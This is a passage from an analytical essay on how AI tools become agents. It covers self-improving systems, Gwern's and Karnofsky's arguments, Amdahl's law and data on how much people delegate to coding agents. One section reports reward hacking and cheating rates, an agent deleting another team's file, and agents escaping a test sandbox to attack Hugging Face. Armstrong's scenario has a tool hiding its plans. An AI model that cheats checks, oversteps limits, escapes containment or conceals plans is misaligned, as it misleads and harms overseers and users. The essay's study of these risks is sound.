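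*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other recent systems that vary the same design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes account of how well an agent's descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

### Who sets the score

None of the recent systems could change the score that determined which of its changes counted as improvements.

| System | What it could improve | Who set the score | Could it change the score? |
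|---|---|---|---|
| Superoptimiser | Other programs | Its user | No |
| EURISKO | Its heuristics, including those for finding heuristics | Lenat and the rules of each task | In part |
| Learned optimisers | Their own training method | The researchers | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Whatever program the user supplied | The user | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | The researchers, by choosing the tests | No |
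| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the improver | The researchers, by choosing the tests | No |

EURISKO is the partial exception because it kept ratings of its own heuristics. Lenat reported that one heuristic rose nearly to the top of the ratings by adding its own name to the records of valuable discoveries, though the heuristic itself had not improved.

In the robot task, hyperagents wrote the scoring rules used to train the robot. The researchers judged the result by their own measure, which in the final test was how high the robot raised its body. The best agents wrote rules that made it jump, while agents from the hand-adapted system often wrote rules that only made it stand tall. A program can therefore be inventive in designing another system's objective without choosing any part of its own.

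The researchers also kept the language models and the rules for choosing parents fixed, although the Hyperagents team tried making those rules editable in a preliminary experiment. Fixing the score doesn't ensure that the program does what people want. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that changes made to raise a test score might also introduce security flaws, and the problem could worsen over many generations if the tests didn't check for it. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents they produced.

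### How far AI now automates AI research

In AI companies, people and coding agents improve AI together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". The company says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

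METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks investigating how much help from AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

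Even so, eight times as much code has produced far less than eight times as much progress. Writing code was only part of the work, and agents do some parts better than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI, where agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models, and OpenAI described humans as "still central" to developing AI.

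Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a doubling in pace doesn't show that it is compounding, because the doubling is the total gain so far, and a *k* below 1 can produce it as easily as a *k* above 1. A better test is whether the faster research is producing larger gains than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This suggests that the process isn't about to stall, but doesn't show that it will run away.

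The company's staff still choose what to train the next model for and whether to release it. If the whole arrangement is a self-improving system, that system includes several thousand people, who supply its goals.

### Self-improvement without independent agency

A backup daemon could become extremely good at inventing ways to improve itself and still follow the same rules about what to copy and when. It would choose its methods more independently, but it would have no more control than before over what to protect or when to stop, and its only goals would still be those the administrator gave it.

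A self-improving program on a sealed computer is a harder case. Suppose the program searches for shorter ways to sort a list of numbers, and rewrites its own search method whenever a test shows that the new method finds answers sooner. It has no network connection, and after a week it prints its best answer and stops. From the outside it looks like a tool, much like the hospital's rota solver, except that its search improves as it runs.

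Someone could object that the program does act on its own code. Franklin and Graesser allowed a file system to count as an environment, and this program senses its files, changes them and is later affected by the changes. It would probably also pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would make different changes if those were the ones that sped it up. So it may be an agent, even an independent one, in an environment made up of its own files. This conclusion is much weaker than the one that worried people in 2012, which concerned goals in the outside world.

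The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't support the sufficiency claim either. Self-improvement made its agent better at its job, but the system contained an agent from the start, because its first version could open files, run commands and judge when a repair was finished.

Keeping a search sealed takes some care, however, because these systems test new code by running it, and code can do things its user didn't expect. The Hyperagents researchers ran theirs in a restricted workspace with time limits and no general internet access. Without such limits, a search might find that the easiest way to raise its score was to interfere with the evaluator or another computer. It would then be affecting the outside world although nobody had given it a goal there.

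### Independent agency without self-improvement

A dog trying to get out of a garden may look for a gap in the fence, try digging under it, and give up when it starts to rain. It chooses its own subgoals and methods and decides when to stop. But neither dogs nor people can redesign the way their brains learn, and Yudkowsky's argument about AI depends on the difference between people and an AI that could. If independent agency required improving the improver in his sense, no animal or person would ever have been an independent agent.

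A defender could lower the requirement so that ordinary learning counts. The dog would then qualify if it remembered the gap the next day. But tuning is also a simple kind of learning, so the requirement would no longer separate dogs from FFTW. It would also exclude someone with amnesia so severe that they can't retain anything new, even though they can still decide to make lunch, notice that there is no bread and go to the shop.

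Coding agents provide a cleaner test because engineers can switch off self-improvement and leave everything else unchanged. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved half of its SWE-bench tasks. If the researchers stopped the outer loop so that the agent could no longer edit its own code, it would still solve about half and be just as free to choose which files to open and what to try next, so it would be strange to say that it had stopped being an independent agent.

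Most coding agents already work this way, with a language model that doesn't change. An agent may write notes or a small script that helps it later in the same task, so self-improvement is partly a matter of degree. But an agent that does neither can still count as choosing its own methods.

The administrator's original wording is a little harder to refute, because it only required thinking up new optimisations, which could be for other programs. A coding agent that finds a new way to speed up a website meets that condition without improving itself. But if choosing subgoals is enough for independence, the earlier program that maintains a website with fifty standard repairs still counts against the administrator's wording.

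### Speed and predictability

The administrator wanted scripts to be predictable, which is a good reason to be wary of self-improvement even if self-improvement doesn't make something an agent. A daemon that never changes will do next month what it did in last month's tests, as long as its surroundings stay similar. If it has rewritten itself since then, those test results may no longer apply because they came from a different program.

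Zhang and colleagues warned in 2026 that self-improving systems could evolve far more rapidly than people can audit them. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. A reviewer who needed a full working day for each would take 16 weeks. The researchers kept a record of every change, which lets people trace a fault afterwards but doesn't speed up the review. A change to the improver is even harder to review, because it mainly affects changes that haven't been made yet.

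If *k* stays well below 1, this problem is temporary, because the changes soon become too small to matter. If *k* is near or above 1, the reviewers fall further behind with each round. So someone responsible for a self-improving program has good reason to measure its returns, whether or not they call the program an agent.

Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by checking what a search produces rather than the search itself. AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres is code that engineers can read, and it doesn't rewrite itself after they install it. When AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler circuit for a chip, the circuit had to pass tests confirming that it still did the same calculation. An administrator could likewise let a program search for improvements overnight and install them only after somebody had tested them in the morning.

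## Why people turn tools into agents

An administrator who tests a program's overnight improvements each morning will probably find that nearly all of them work. The testing takes an hour, and nobody benefits from the improvements until it is finished. The administrator may eventually let the program install them itself. Gwern argued that people will keep making changes like this because agents are worth more to their users than tools and are better at learning and reasoning.

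### The person as the slow step

Suppose a program takes ten minutes to write a repair and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Making the program ten times faster cuts the whole job from 20 minutes to 11. However fast the program becomes, the job will still take at least ten minutes because the person has to check the repair.

This limit is called Amdahl's law. If the person accounts for a fraction *h* of the original time, and the software becomes *s* times faster, then:

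```
speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)
```

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/*h*. With *h* at one half, it can never exceed two.

| Speed of the program | Writing | Checking | Total | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min | 1 | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 1 min | 10 min | 11 min | 1.82 | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.1 min | 10 min | 10.1 min | 1.98 | 101 times |

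The last column shows why Gwern thought tools were unstable. Removing the person from the original job only doubles its speed, but removing the person once the program is 100 times faster makes the job 101 times faster. Every improvement to a tool therefore makes it more tempting to turn it into an agent.

Gwern's example was high-frequency trading, where people are so slow that a firm that kept one in the loop would be at a crippling disadvantage. People can also be scarce. He pointed out that the US Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones. And users often want a result rather than advice about how to get it. For example, a driver who asks for a route would usually prefer to have the car drive itself.

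One of his real cases is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the system could lead users "toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar videos. Accounting for its effects on people made the system more valuable, but it is also a reason to worry about the system.

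However, Amdahl's law only covers time. Suppose one unchecked repair in a hundred causes a failure that takes 20 hours to fix. That adds an average of 12 minutes per repair, so a ten-minute check saves time if the reviewer catches more than five out of six bad repairs. If the program improves until only one repair in a thousand is bad, the average falls to 1.2 minutes, and checking every repair takes more time than it saves. Gwern accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow people down, but he thought the pressure would always be there.

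### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's other argument is about learning. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 strengths of a disinfectant and wants to find the weakest one that works. Trying them in random order would probably take hundreds of tests. A program that picks the middle strength, then the middle of whichever half remains, needs only about ten, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves roughly one.

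Gwern cites similar theoretical results. On some simple problems, a program that learns from random examples needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to a fraction ε, but a program that chooses its examples needs a number proportional only to log(1/ε). He lists similar choices at other levels, such as which part of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard question, and how to design the next neural network.

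Learning some skills seems to require acting. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a program that only studied the record couldn't learn to grip anything. A robot can make progress by trying its best guess, seeing what happens and adjusting. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of people's games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in those records.

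These examples support giving programs more choices, but not always more power over the outside world. The disinfectant program only has to output a number, and a person can run the test. Karnofsky had already accepted that a tool could collect data through a few simple actions. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer, and any tool that runs a search could do something similar. The robot arm supports Gwern's argument better, because a simulation may leave out details of real objects that matter for gripping them.

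### The proof that an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except report, so every policy open to a tool is also open to an agent:

```
best value over agent policies ≥ best value over tool policies
```

Adding options can't lower a maximum, so the inequality is correct. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may not produce either. Gwern mentions two conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

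When the first condition fails, an agent can do worse than a tool that reports every fault to a person. Suppose a program deals with ten faults a week. For nine of them, acting at once saves ten minutes compared with reporting the fault. For the tenth, acting destroys data and loses three hours. A perfect agent acts on the nine, reports the tenth and saves 90 minutes a week. An agent that can't tell them apart acts on all ten and loses 90 minutes a week. An agent that always acts on the harmless faults has to recognise more than half of the dangerous ones to do better than the tool.

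The proof also assumes that the agent and the tool have the same information. A company might let a program with no network connection read its customers' records, but refuse them to a program that can send email. The agent would then have less information than the tool and might do worse, even if it would never have emailed anyone. A user may also want a program that can't act. An agent that has so far chosen only to report gives less assurance than a program with no code for doing anything else.

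### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong suggested that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. In his scenario, the tool's owners ask it for the best plan to achieve some goal using their resources, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is one of those resources, and may be more capable than anything else they own. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the tool's software into another design or arranging for people to always follow the tool's advice.

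A commenter objected that a tool with a limited instruction, such as to make a million paperclips and stop, would not turn itself into an agent that never stopped. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits the tool, but not the plan. He added that he could describe a simple imaginary case where the argument was true, and that the question was how far it applied outside such cases.

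A route planner can't propose setting up an agent, because all its candidates are routes, but a language model can. If someone asks one how to keep a shop's website running overnight, a sensible answer might be to set up an agent. The model doesn't need a motive to give that answer, since it may simply be the best plan. But it seems too broad to say that an agent is the best plan for almost any goal. A short script is a better way to copy files every night, because it is cheaper and more predictable. An agent is a better plan when the work involves many decisions that nobody can list in advance.

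Armstrong added that a tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. To do so, the tool would have to choose its reports for their effects on readers, as in Yudkowsky's example of the patient.

Another commenter asked how anyone could stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This better describes what happened. Developers connected language models to files, browsers and email because it was useful, without needing a model to suggest it.

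### The case for doing without agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could become extremely capable without taking the form of a single agent. He imagined a large collection of services, each performing bounded tasks such as translating a text. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving. It would offer agents among its products but would not depend on them to improve.

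To design a bridge in this way, a city could use one service to survey the site, another to produce designs and a third to test them for weaknesses. People would then choose one of the designs. Drexler argued that human oversight adds value to such work and that competition gives organisations little reason to hand over strategic decisions.

Amdahl's law gives his claim some support. If officials take one day to choose a design and the rest of the work takes 100 days, removing the officials saves only about 1% of the time. But if the services that do the rest become 100 times faster, the whole job takes two days and the officials account for half of it. People would then have to care enough about which bridge got built to accept the delay of choosing it themselves. Caring about the choice is a good reason for a city to accept that delay, but perhaps not for a trading firm.

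Drexler's view allows for agents. He accepted that people could model individual services as agents, and a coding agent that stops after repairing one program fits his account quite well. His prediction is right if systems with bounded tasks do most of the valuable work, including AI research, and customers gain little from systems with broad, lasting goals. It is wrong if companies that hand their strategy to systems with such goals consistently do better than those that don't.

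The computer scientist Boaz Barak offered a different reply to Gwern. He accepted that agents were useful, that people would build them, and that a person need not always be in the loop. His claim was about where their intelligence comes from. He thought that training a model to predict a fixed collection of data was hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He described GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as a huge text predictor with a light adapter on top, and said the predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computation.

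Barak is right if most of a model's ability continues to come from prediction and developers can easily turn the same predictor into different products. His figure already looks dated, because in July 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, reported using about as much computation for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for its initial training. But developers still begin with prediction, and Gwern himself called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. The two views are fairly compatible if a model first learns about the world from text and then learns to act by trying things.

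In 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals in the world. One part would propose theories to explain observations. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories, and give a probability for each answer. The system would be designed to explain why people write what they do, instead of imitating them as GPT-3 does.

The proposal includes using the Scientist AI to check each command before an agent carries it out. It would estimate the probability that the command would cause serious harm and block the command if the estimate was too high. For example, if the limit was one in a thousand and the Scientist AI estimated a one in fifty chance that a command would erase the only copy of some records, it would block that command.

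This would work only if the probabilities were accurate even for actions unlike any in the training data, and if the checker let enough harmless actions through to be useful. As a scientist, it would succeed if it helped people make discoveries about as well as an agent that ran its own experiments. It could avoid part of Gwern's second argument by ranking possible experiments, as the disinfectant program did, and leaving people to run them, but it couldn't avoid the delay. A Scientist AI that supervises an agent is better evidence that non-agents are safe than that people can do without agents.

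### One language model in five programs

Language models are a good test of these arguments because engineers can use a model as either a tool or an agent without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Suppose an online shop has a model already trained for conversation.

The shop's engineers can run the model simply as a text predictor. A program gives the model the words "Your parcel will arrive on", and the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The program picks one of these pieces, adds it to the end and repeats.

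To make a chatbot, the engineers write a program that gives the model the shop's instructions and the conversation so far. The program displays the model's reply, then waits for the customer to write again.

The engineers can also use the model in a workflow whose steps they set in advance. A script reads each customer email and uses the model to classify it as being about a delivery, a refund or something else. The script then looks up the order, has the model draft a reply, and puts the draft in a queue for an employee. If the engineers later let the script send the drafts itself, the workflow becomes a daemon, although the model does the same work as before.

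An agent loop lets the model's output determine the order:

```
history = [instructions, request]
repeat up to 50 times:
    output = model(history)
    if output is a final answer:
        return output
    if output.action is permitted:
        result = carry_out(output.action)
    else:
        result = "not permitted"
    history = history + [output, result]
return "step limit reached"
```

If a customer asks where a parcel is, the first output might be a request to look up the order. The program looks it up and adds the result to `history`. If the order is with a courier, the next output might be a request to check the courier's website. If the parcel is lost, the third might be a request to send a replacement, even though nobody specified these three steps.

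Finally, a scheduler can start the loop every hour, so that an agent looks for late parcels before any customer complains.

| Program around the model | What it adds | What determines the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | Repeated choice of the next piece of text | A fixed rule |
| Chatbot | Instructions and a record of the conversation | The person |
| Workflow | Data from other programs and a use for the output | The engineers' script |
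| Agent loop | Permitted actions and their results | The model's output |
| Scheduled agent | A start without a request | A timer, then the model's output |

People disagree about where on this list agents begin. Anthropic's studies define an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, while Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses a definition in which a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A chatbot that can make one web search before it replies meets the first definition but not the second.

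The five programs support part of Karnofsky's argument, because the model can be separated from whatever carries out its suggestions. They also show why a system with a light adapter, in Barak's sense, can still be an agent. The loop is only a few lines long and does no training. Making it reliable is harder, and developers now train models to do well inside such loops.

### How much people hand over

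The best public evidence on how people use coding agents comes from companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat.

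The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people were learning to trust the agent with longer jobs and not just that the agent was becoming more capable. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in.

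This fits Gwern's account of people as the slow step. Anthropic also looked at actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which have more steps to approve. About 73% of all actions appeared to have a person in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures rely on Claude's classification of the records, and Anthropic couldn't always see what its customers' systems did with an action afterwards.

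Software engineering accounted for nearly half of those actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Software may be unusually easy to hand over, because tests can check much of the work and programmers can undo most mistakes. Amdahl's law also applies to hospitals and courts, but unchecked errors there do more harm.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a later sample of about 400,000 sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of public projects with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late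 2025.

The work users gave the agent also changed. Repairing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes installing and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in operating software can affect customers immediately, whereas a bad repair may have no effect until someone installs it.

The sample probably understates how much people delegate, because it excluded sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of use. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes products that run coding agents in the background, on a schedule or from a list of waiting tasks. People then step in only when something fails, so a programmer who works this way has much the same job as Bainbridge's plant operators.

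### Means that users did not intend

When people leave execution decisions to an agent, the agent chooses how to do the task. One way this can go wrong is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A student who memorises leaked exam answers does the same thing.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began reporting in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios and counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using.

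| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Turning a tool into an agent gives it the opportunity to cheat, but some agents cheat far more often than others. The estimates are imprecise: the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But this imprecision can't explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8% across the agents. They all faced the same scenarios, so most of the difference probably comes from the models and how their developers trained them. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

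Models also cheat in other tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI testing institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules in the institute's cybersecurity tests, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. Faisal describes a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

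How an agent pursues its goal can depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

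These tests measure what agents do in situations where researchers can detect cheating, so their rates may not apply to everyday work. Reports from users are closer to everyday work but harder to trust. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% concerned agents that did more than their users wanted, 17% involved destructive actions and 6% involved reward hacking. The model rated 3.4% of the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't provide a failure rate because the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

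These examples weaken the argument for treating an agent as a tool with the last step automated. A person who received a list of files to delete could have asked the other team first, but the agent's user found out only after the files were deleted. The examples don't show that the agents had goals of their own. An agent that cheats to pass a test is still pursuing a goal someone gave it, at least as the test measures it.

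### How Karnofsky's forecast has fared

Karnofsky predicted in 2012 that highly capable AI would work as a tool by default, and for about a decade the forecast looked good. The language models that made AI popular answered questions and left people to act on the answers. In 2023, one commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited him with partly foreseeing these models. But the commenter thought Gwern's opposing view was proving right in the end, because developers were already turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

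The later evidence supports that judgement. Developers kept the model separate from the code that acts, as Karnofsky said they could, and then added that code because customers wanted it. Coding agents now carry out long series of actions, and many experienced users don't approve each one. The forecast was wrong about what people would choose to build, at least for software, where AI agents are most common.

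He did better on a part of the problem that many people expected to be very hard. His pseudocode needed a function that could interpret a request as well as a person does, and language models come much closer to this than any software did in 2012. Another commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that a robot controlled by such a model would probably fill a cauldron on request without flooding the room. But the cheating tests showed that a model can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

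Gwern's forecast has held up better, though the way people use agents clearly supports only his economic argument. His claim that agents would also be more intelligent is harder to assess, because today's agents get much of their knowledge from models trained to predict fixed collections of text. Reinforcement learning has since made those models better at long tasks, as he expected.

Karnofsky's picture now holds mostly for planning. In the sessions Anthropic studied up to April 2026, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. If people start to hand over decisions about what to do just as readily, Drexler's forecast will also be in doubt.

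## Why the line is blurry

People usually hand over decisions to software a few at a time, so it is hard to say when a particular tool became an agent. The line is also blurry because two programs may differ in ways that don't fit on one scale, whether a program is an agent may depend on what an observer counts as part of it, and a program that only answers questions may need very little extra code to start acting. A better definition would help with only some of these problems.

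### One approval at a time

Suppose a program deletes 1,000 old files every night and asks an administrator to approve each deletion. It is a tool, because the administrator decides whether it acts. If it asked about only 999 files and deleted the last one without asking, it would be strange to say that this one file had made it an agent. The same goes for 998 and every lower number, yet a program that asks about none of the files is a daemon.

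This is a version of the heap paradox, traditionally credited to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to leave something that isn't a heap, yet someone who takes enough grains will have no heap left. For the deletion program, the argument is:

1. A program that gets approval for all 1,000 deletions is a tool.
2. If a program that gets approval for *n* deletions is a tool, so is one that gets approval for *n* − 1.
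3. Therefore, a program that gets approval for none of its deletions is a tool.

Both premises look true and the conclusion follows from them, but the conclusion is false. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think the second premise fails at one exact number, which nobody can discover. Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, consider every reasonable way of making the word "tool" precise. One definition might require 900 approvals and another 500. Since every definition has a cut-off, they hold that a cut-off exists, even though no single number is the cut-off in all of them.

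Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees. If "this program is a tool" is completely true at 1,000 approvals, 0.999 true at 999, and so on down to zero, then each use of the second premise is 0.999 true. The argument uses it 1,000 times, and the small losses add up until the conclusion is completely false. Of these views, this one best fits the system administrator's 2012 description of a "gradient".

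An administrator doesn't need to choose between these theories, because the number of approvals is more informative than either word. But that number can be misleading if the administrator approves deletions without reading the file names.

### Programs that nobody can rank

Counting approvals works when only one thing varies. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. The agents in one paper were language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other learned tasks such as hide and seek by trial and error. Bent proposes rating every agent on five dimensions, each with three levels. The table gives Bent's examples of the lowest and highest levels.

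| Dimension | Threshold level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with surroundings | A factory arm that picks up parts from set places | A household robot that cooks and cleans |
| Complexity of goals | A stock-control system that rearranges a warehouse | A teaching system that sets a student's learning goals |
| Coherence over time | A smart home that remembers recent preferences | A research system that draws on experiments from months ago |
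| Learning | A document sorter that engineers retrain in batches | A traffic system that applies one district's lessons to another |
| Autonomy | A trading program that halts when its data look wrong | A factory controller that finds ways around unfamiliar breakdowns |

One system clearly ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Bent's four examples happen to line up this way, from an imaginary automated scientist at the top to a robot vacuum cleaner at the bottom. But the vacuum cleaner and a coding agent that keeps no memory between tasks can't be ranked this way. The coding agent has more complex goals and many more possible actions, but the vacuum cleaner has more coherence over time, because it keeps a map of the house and a record of where it has cleaned.

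Pairs that cannot be ranked are common in principle. Five dimensions with three levels each allow 243 different profiles, which form 29,403 pairs. Only 7,533 of these, about a quarter, can be ranked. Real systems are probably easier to rank because the dimensions tend to rise together. Bent notes, for example, that a system that remembers more can usually learn more. Adding up the levels would give every remaining pair a ranking or a tie, but only by treating one step of memory as exactly equal to one step of autonomy, which is hard to justify.

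Bent also sets three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable effect on its surroundings, pursue its goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of those surroundings between interactions. A backup daemon fails because it doesn't plan, while a coding agent passes. These requirements still leave the line blurry. The effect has to be "meaningful", and Bent accepts that recommendation systems and language models with tools could fall on either side, depending on the details.

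Bent doesn't apply the requirements consistently either. Bent excludes older expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, partly because they don't learn, but learning isn't one of the three requirements. The five ratings are the more useful half of the proposal. An administrator could learn a good deal about a program from them even if nobody could agree on whether to call it an agent.

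### Where the program ends

A calculator that works out 15% of $80 is clearly a tool. Suppose a shop puts the same calculation into a program that tracks a competitor's prices, works out a discount and changes the price on the shop's website. The whole program would meet Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, even though the part that multiplies is still just a calculator.

Two people who argue about whether a system is an agent may be talking about different things. This is common with language models, where one person means the model alone and the other means the model together with the program that acts on its output. They can settle this part of the argument by saying what they count as part of the system.

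### What a program does and what it could do

A chatbot on a shop's website may only answer questions, but an engineer could put the same model into an agent loop in an afternoon. Whether the chatbot is nearly an agent depends on which changes an observer allows. With enough extra code, anything can become part of an agent, as the calculator did.

The two cases still differ in how much the extra code has to do. The shop's engineers had to write code to monitor prices and decide when to change them, while the calculator supplied only arithmetic. An agent loop leaves those decisions to the model. A calculator in the same loop would do nothing, because an output like "12" doesn't name an action. So one way to judge how close a tool is to being an agent is to count the decisions its wrapper would have to make for it.

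### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel and colleagues extend the problem of boundaries to agency as a whole. They take four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that applying each one requires first making a choice. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

An agent must have a boundary, but observers can draw it in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. An observer might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, an observer can include a learning program's random number generator in the program or leave it out. Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's proof that such a choice can change which policy counts as best.

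An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. Kenton and colleagues' causal test can help sort such cases, but someone must first choose which variables to include. An observer who records only the weather and the boiler will conclude that cold days turn the boiler on, while one who also records the position of the thermostat's switch will find that the switch turns it on.

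The third condition is having a goal, but any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees, and an observer could say that this output is its goal. In an extreme case, researchers inferring a system's goals from its behaviour could suppose that every outcome is worth zero to it. No action would then be better than any other, so anything the system did would be consistent with maximising its score. An observer has to choose a further principle to rule out such goals.

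Finally, an agent must adapt. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system adapts to something, so what matters is what it adapts to. A thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder but never changes its switching rule, so whether it adapts depends on which kind of change counts as adaptation.

Since agency requires all four, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of it is relative to a frame. That seems right, but they also call the choices "arbitrary", which doesn't follow. Speed is relative to a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Both speeds are correct, but someone working out when the passenger will reach the dining car has a good reason to use 5 km/h.

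An administrator deciding which programs may delete files has an equally good reason to draw the boundary around everything that runs under one user account, because the computer grants permissions to accounts. Abel and colleagues could reply that the administrator's purpose is itself a choice. That would make agency relative to a purpose, but people can give reasons for their purposes and can be wrong about which frame serves them. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame but mention usefulness as a possible principle, and if that principle works, the choice isn't arbitrary.

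Their argument also allows for systems that get the same verdict in every frame, since they claim only that "many" systems count as adaptive in one frame and not in another. The broken thermostat, for example, never changes its output, so it doesn't adapt even if any change in output counts as adapting. It isn't an agent whatever goal an observer gives it, unless the observer moves the system's boundary to include something else.

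The working thermostat does depend on the frame, but each frame gives it a definite answer:

| Choice | Frame A | Frame B | Frame C |
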